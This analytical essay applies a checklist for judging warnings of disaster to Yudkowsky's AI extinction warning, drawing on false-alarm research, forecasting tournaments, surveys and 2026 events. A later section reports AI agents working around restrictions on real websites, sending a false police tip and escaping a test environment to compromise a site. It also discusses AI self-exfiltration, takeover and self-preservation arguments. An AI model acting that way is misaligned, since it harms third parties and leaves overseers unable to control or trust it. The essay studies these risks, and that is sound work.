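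Unlike Clarke and Eddy, Mazur compared true warnings with false ones. Warnings more often proved true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when they appeared alone rather than alongside other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. These findings give some support to Clarke's insistence on recognised experts with data, and count slightly against Yudkowsky, who worked at an institute of his own. But Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and a citizen, at a time when other scares were in the news. Mazur's rules are only probabilistic, and he drew them from a small set of health cases.

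The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has the same slant as Clarke and Eddy's book. Most of its cases, like those in the 2001 volume that preceded it, are true warnings that governments failed to act on. For the 2001 volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, Y2K was a possible case for later study.

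*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, examines 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight. They classed 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 no regulator had acted, in 7 the critics had looked at too narrow a part of the risk, and in 6 the difficulty was a trade-off between two risks.

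Hansen and Tickner tested complaints about false alarms, mostly from critics of regulation, rather than a sample of warnings, so their 4 false positives in 88 cases don't show how often warnings are false. They also counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, for example, but that scare doesn't count because no government withdrew the vaccine. The same requirement excludes false warnings that everybody ignored, which are the kind a search for Cassandras has to weed out.

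The count of false positives also depends on Hansen and Tickner's burden of proof. If half of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them, the count would rise from 4 to 20. It first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the paper's criteria could label even a non-existent risk "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Individual cases are also disputed. The Resources review calls the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

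Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would bring catastrophe, though the AI debate needs one. Marcel2, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, asked several people in AI safety for such a dataset and found none. Critics of AI warnings often mention old panics about bicycles and electricity. Marcel2 wanted to know how many such warnings came from people building the technology, and how many could have withstood scrutiny at the time.

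Such a list would be hard to make. One commenter in the same discussion argued that Y2K was a true warning and that the computers kept working because many people fixed them. When people heed a true warning, the predicted disaster may not happen, so the warning can look false afterward. Warnings of human extinction are also hard to judge because, as Marcel2 mentions in passing, nobody would be here to record one that had come true. The failure of every past extinction warning is therefore weaker evidence against the next one than it seems.

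In "Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky respond to the history of false alarms. They agree that people often panic over nothing, cite the hole in the ozone layer as a real danger, and conclude that "you have to actually look at the details of each case". That is right, but examining the details takes time, and somebody has to decide which cases to examine first.

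### What a high score can justify

The coefficient is best suited to choosing which warnings to examine first, which is also its main purpose in the book. In the example, someone with time to check 310 warnings would find about six true ones by picking at random and 16 by following the scores. If the invented rates are roughly right, that is a real improvement, even though 294 of the warnings checked would be false.

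Garber asks how much a government should spend on identifying threats. Suppose each check costs $1 million and always gives the right answer, and finding a true warning saves $100 million after paying for the response. Checking the 310 high scores costs $310 million and saves $1.6 billion. Checking the other 690 costs $690 million and finds four true warnings, which saves only $400 million. The high scores are worth checking as long as a true warning saves more than about $19 million. Without the checklist, checking all 1,000 is worthwhile only if a true warning saves more than $50 million. If it saves more than about $173 million, even the low scores are worth checking, and the checklist only determines which warnings to check first. Many of the disasters in the book were large enough to exceed that last threshold.

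Officials' incentives also favor checking a warning, since an inquiry that finds nothing embarrasses hardly anyone. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a policymaker who acts on a warning that doesn't come true faces visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across the whole system.

The sums change if a government goes straight from a high score to an expensive remedy. At $1 billion each, a government that acted on all 310 warnings would spend $294 billion on false ones. The American government did something like this, on a smaller scale, in 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix and one died. The warning came from leading experts and fitted three accepted theories about flu epidemics, so it would have scored well on the factors that bear on whether a warning is true. One adviser suggested stockpiling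 the vaccine until there was a clearer signal, but the director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it would then take too long. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December the centre had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare neurological disease that evidence linked to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. Mazur's publisher adds that regulators who act on a false warning lose credibility for the next one.

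Someone who favours an international halt to AI development could accept all this and reply that 5% is enough, because even a small chance of saving everyone's life might justify an enormous sacrifice. That reply has a respectable basis in a rule that Page proposed in 1978. As a National Academies text describes it, the rule weighs the harm from a missed danger and the harm from a false alarm by the probability of each. Page argued that where the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify acting.

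But Page's rule needs probabilities, and the coefficient does not supply any. The 5% came from an invented base rate and two invented error rates, and with other numbers it could be 79% or a fraction of 1%. The size of the loss comes from the warning. If a high score and a terrible enough prediction justified any remedy, money would always go first to whichever high scorer predicted the worst disaster. The remedy has risks too. According to another National Academies passage, the case for erring on the side of caution assumes that there are no significant opportunity costs and that removing the hazard will not create significant new risks. A halt to AI would give up whatever good the halted systems might have done, and governments would have to enforce it against countries that refused to join.

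An inspection changes the probability before anyone has to pay for the remedy. Suppose, more realistically than before, that inspectors confirm 90% of the true warnings among the 310 and 10% of the false ones. About 44 warnings remain, and a third of them are true. The case for an expensive measure is now much stronger, almost entirely because of what the inspectors learned about the danger. For AI, that means evidence on how quickly systems can improve themselves and whether anyone can control their goals. Yudkowsky would object that inspection takes time and that a halt could come too late, as the vaccine might have in 1976. He may be right, but his objection depends on how fast AI progresses, and a high score on the checklist is not evidence that it will progress that fast.

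## What forecasting records and events since 2017 add

Clarke and Eddy's checklist favours recognised experts over outsiders. Old predictions about AI can test that preference, because many have had time to come true or fail. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five famous predictions. In the two oldest, an outsider did better than the experts.

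The experts were the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed an early IBM computer. They proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Their plan split the work into sensible parts, and they knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do. Armstrong and colleagues think the estimate would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but it was badly wrong.

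In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that the field's optimism would fade. He gave good reasons, including that the programs of the day couldn't handle the ambiguity of human language or the importance of context. But he went too far in suggesting that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do.

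Dreyfus would have counted as an orthogonal thinker and a questioner, and certainly as off-putting. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, thought researchers might have acted on Dreyfus's criticisms much earlier if he had been less aggressive. But Dreyfus would have failed on technical expertise, one of the only two factors that are direct evidence of truth, and the Dartmouth group would have passed. Armstrong and colleagues still say that outsiders' predictions about AI are usually wrong and that readers in 1965 had little reason to believe Dreyfus's. His case doesn't favour Yudkowsky over his critics either, since Dreyfus expected less of AI than the experts did.

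A larger sample supports the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match human ability. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Both groups tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The likely explanation is a lack of feedback. Storm-surge modelers can check their models against past hurricanes, but people forecasting human-level AI had no past cases to check their predictions against.

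Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend judging an outsider's prediction without knowing who made it. Readers who already know can imagine that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether their opinion of it changes. This is nearly the opposite of Clarke's advice that the warner matters most.

### Yudkowsky's own record

A record of past predictions is better evidence than a reputation. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) examined Yudkowsky's record after Yudkowsky began writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone.

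The clearest misses are early. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest. He thought it would wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and building an AI that rewrites itself, with little computing power. Garfinkel replies that progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better.

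The nanotechnology prediction seems the most relevant of these because, like the present warning, it was a very confident claim that a new technology would soon cause extinction. Having made it, Yudkowsky does not fit Clarke's picture of a Cassandra as someone predicting disaster for the first time. The predicted date had already passed when Clarke and Eddy found him.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. An alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) objected in the comments that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly made no big claims. The researcher valued Yudkowsky for showing which ideas to take seriously, whatever probabilities he attaches to them. Both thought Yudkowsky overconfident. Garfinkel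 would give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers, while the critic would correct for the overconfidence and still give his general outlook extra weight. Another commenter replied that the probabilities matter for some decisions. For example, whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics into AI safety depends a good deal on whether the chance of doom is under 50% or close to 100%.

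In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly argued for his conclusion about deference and should have explained how he chose his examples. He might also drop the example about arguments from the mathematics of rational choice. He still thinks that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. The critic's point supports examining Yudkowsky's argument, which is all a high coefficient is supposed to justify, while Garfinkel's point is about how much to believe it.

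### Forecasters and researchers on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of deliberation in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. In the institute's 2023 report, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

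By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The forecasters' accuracy so far therefore gives little reason to prefer one estimate of extinction over the other.

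The questions about AI progress went differently. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

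Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the less worried group underestimated it more. That weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% simply because they are good at forecasting, but it doesn't show that 3% is right. The four results mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, and a forecaster can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone. The same forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

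Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. For one version of the question, which also covered permanent disempowerment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which some very high answers must have pulled up. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% to a similar question before the event began, so the estimates depend a good deal on who is surveyed.

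Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded more reassuringly that researchers are on the whole not concerned, based on a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 of them. Both results could be true, because someone who puts the chance at 5% may spend more time worrying about something else. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported the newest survey in November. More than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that policy because of jobs or cyberattacks, but the result still makes "erroneous consensus" harder to apply, since experts no longer agree on a view that the warning contradicts.

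### The four components in December 2026

The AI warning would score differently now from how it would have scored in 2017. The table gives a rough judgement on each factor.

| Component | Fits | Fits only partly | Depends on whether the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Initial occurrence syndrome; magnitude overload | Outlandishness; response availability | Erroneous consensus; invisible obvious |
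| Decision-makers | Agenda inertia; complexity mismatch | Diffusion of responsibility; ideological response rejection | Satisficing; profiles in cowardice; inability to discern the unusual |
| Warner | Proven technical expert; sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety | Data driven; orthogonal thinker; questioner; off-putting personality | None |
| Critics | Personal or professional investment | Non-expert rejection; scientific reticence | "Now is not the time" fallacy |

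The warning still lacks a precedent, but it sounds less outlandish than it did in 2017. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The evidence about self-improvement has changed more. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found a weakness when it asked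 two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that results on self-improvement do not show a self-sustaining acceleration. That seems right, because an explosion would require each improvement to speed up the next by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and choosing experiments well is only part of the work. Still, Yudkowsky's critics can no longer treat software that does AI research as speculation, and now have to argue about how much of the job it can do.

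Evidence about control is also more concrete. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic did not detect and report it for two months. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

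These incidents show that models sometimes get round a barrier on other people's systems to finish a task, and that developers may not notice at once. They do not show a machine with lasting aims of its own, or one that its developers could not stop. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. These reactions are slight evidence against Soares and Yudkowsky's argument that early warning signs would probably not alarm anyone enough to matter, though a partial pause at one company falls far short of the halt they want.

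### Warners inside the companies

In July 2026 employees and executives of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international framework that could slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). A copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*).

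Stronger warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as insisting that this was not "a marketing stunt". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

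Many of these people build the systems they are warning about, so they come much closer than Yudkowsky did in 2017 to the standard Clarke set with Doudna. Their estimates are still judgements, not measurements. Klainerman lists Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, at more than 10% for extinction within ten years, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. They work with the same kind of technology, so such different estimates probably come from different assumptions about what happens next.

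In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The checklist includes "personal or professional investment" only under the critics, but the warners have investments too. A laboratory can profit from a reputation for building something powerful enough to be dangerous, and an established company can afford regulation more easily than a new one. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's essay because he gave up a job, but a sincere insider can still be wrong, as the Dartmouth founders were.

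### Decision-makers who have heard the warning

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That would deal with much of the diffusion of responsibility inside the United States, but none has become law.

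Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, which is close to the warning Clarke and Eddy described in 2017. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill. That order may be sensible for a global problem, but it may also let each country wait for the others to act.

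The Trump administration has a different reason for not acting. Axios reported that it answered the companies' requests for a slowdown with "We can't pause", because China would not. The closest factor is "ideological response rejection", since the administration objects to the remedy, but the label is unfair. Somebody who fully accepts the danger could still object that, if a rival carried on, a country that halted might lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

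Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Again, whether the delay counts as satisficing depends on how real the danger is.

### Critics of the motive and critics of the argument

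Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. China called the companies' earlier appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Both charges concern the warners' motives. They are good reasons to look closely at who would gain from a particular rule, but whether Amodei would profit from regulation doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

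Kraus (2025) examines the argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's book in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

On alignment, Soares and Yudkowsky compare training an AI to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run clever tests and make changes. He also thinks AI systems might help solve the problem. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that any AI able to solve it alone would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus grants the difficulty but does not see how they can rule out a system that is useful and safe enough.

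On whether a hostile AI would win, Kraus distinguishes intelligence from power. Better security could stop the AI from stealing a copy of itself, laboratories could refuse it dangerous materials, and other AI systems could watch its messages. The third question returns to the dispute over speed. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and the first one strong enough to kill everybody, so that safety methods tested on the weak ones fail on the strong one. Kraus says they don't make clear why the break should be so sharp. If ability grows gradually, each generation can help make the next one safer.

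One of his objections has since been partly tested. In the book's story, an AI named Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as soon as its training ends. Its makers do no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus found that combination implausible. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). By then the companies were testing their models and politicians were arguing about control, so Kraus was right that the world would not be as oblivious as the one in the story. But the American bills were still only proposals. The proof shows that the story's mathematical ability was realistic, but it isn't evidence about whether Claude has dangerous goals.

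McCluskey, reviewing the same book on Bayesian Investor, calls it "implausibly certain of doom" but still thinks its warnings about what is possible ought to worry people. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2014 about Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and protect itself. They found strong support for the claim that an AI could behave this way, but thought it would take further assumptions to show that one very likely would. Critics of Soares and Yudkowsky often accept that superintelligent AI could cause disaster but dispute that it will.

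McCluskey also noticed that some national security professionals who had previously been quiet about AI endorsed the book. Eddy had already spoken publicly about AI, but his endorsement went further than *Warnings*, which left the verdict on Yudkowsky to the reader.

### Scoring a warning that is no longer ignored

Clarke and Eddy built their checklist around people like van Heerden and Markopolos, whom officials ignored. By December 2026 the AI warning had reached a prime minister, the US Congress and most of the public, and the heads of the AI companies were repeating parts of it. Governments have not adopted the remedy Yudkowsky wants, but many of its opponents have heard his argument and disagree with it.

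Better evidence does not necessarily mean a higher score, as in McCluskey's scoring of the Madoff case. The warners have more expertise and better data than in 2017, but the warning is less outlandish, more people are trying to take responsibility for it, and fewer experts dismiss it. A user who adds up the factors could therefore get a lower score now than in 2017.

A user who follows the checklist as written will discount a critic who owns shares in an AI company but has no instruction to discount a warner who owns shares in the same company. Applying the test to both sides would be fairer, but it would exclude many of the best-informed people on each. Users can still ask both sides for claims that others can check, such as how much faster research goes when AI does more of it, or how often a model works around a restriction after its developers have tried to stop it. Clarke's challenge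 to prove the data wrong is much easier to apply to such claims than it was to Yudkowsky's argument in 2017.
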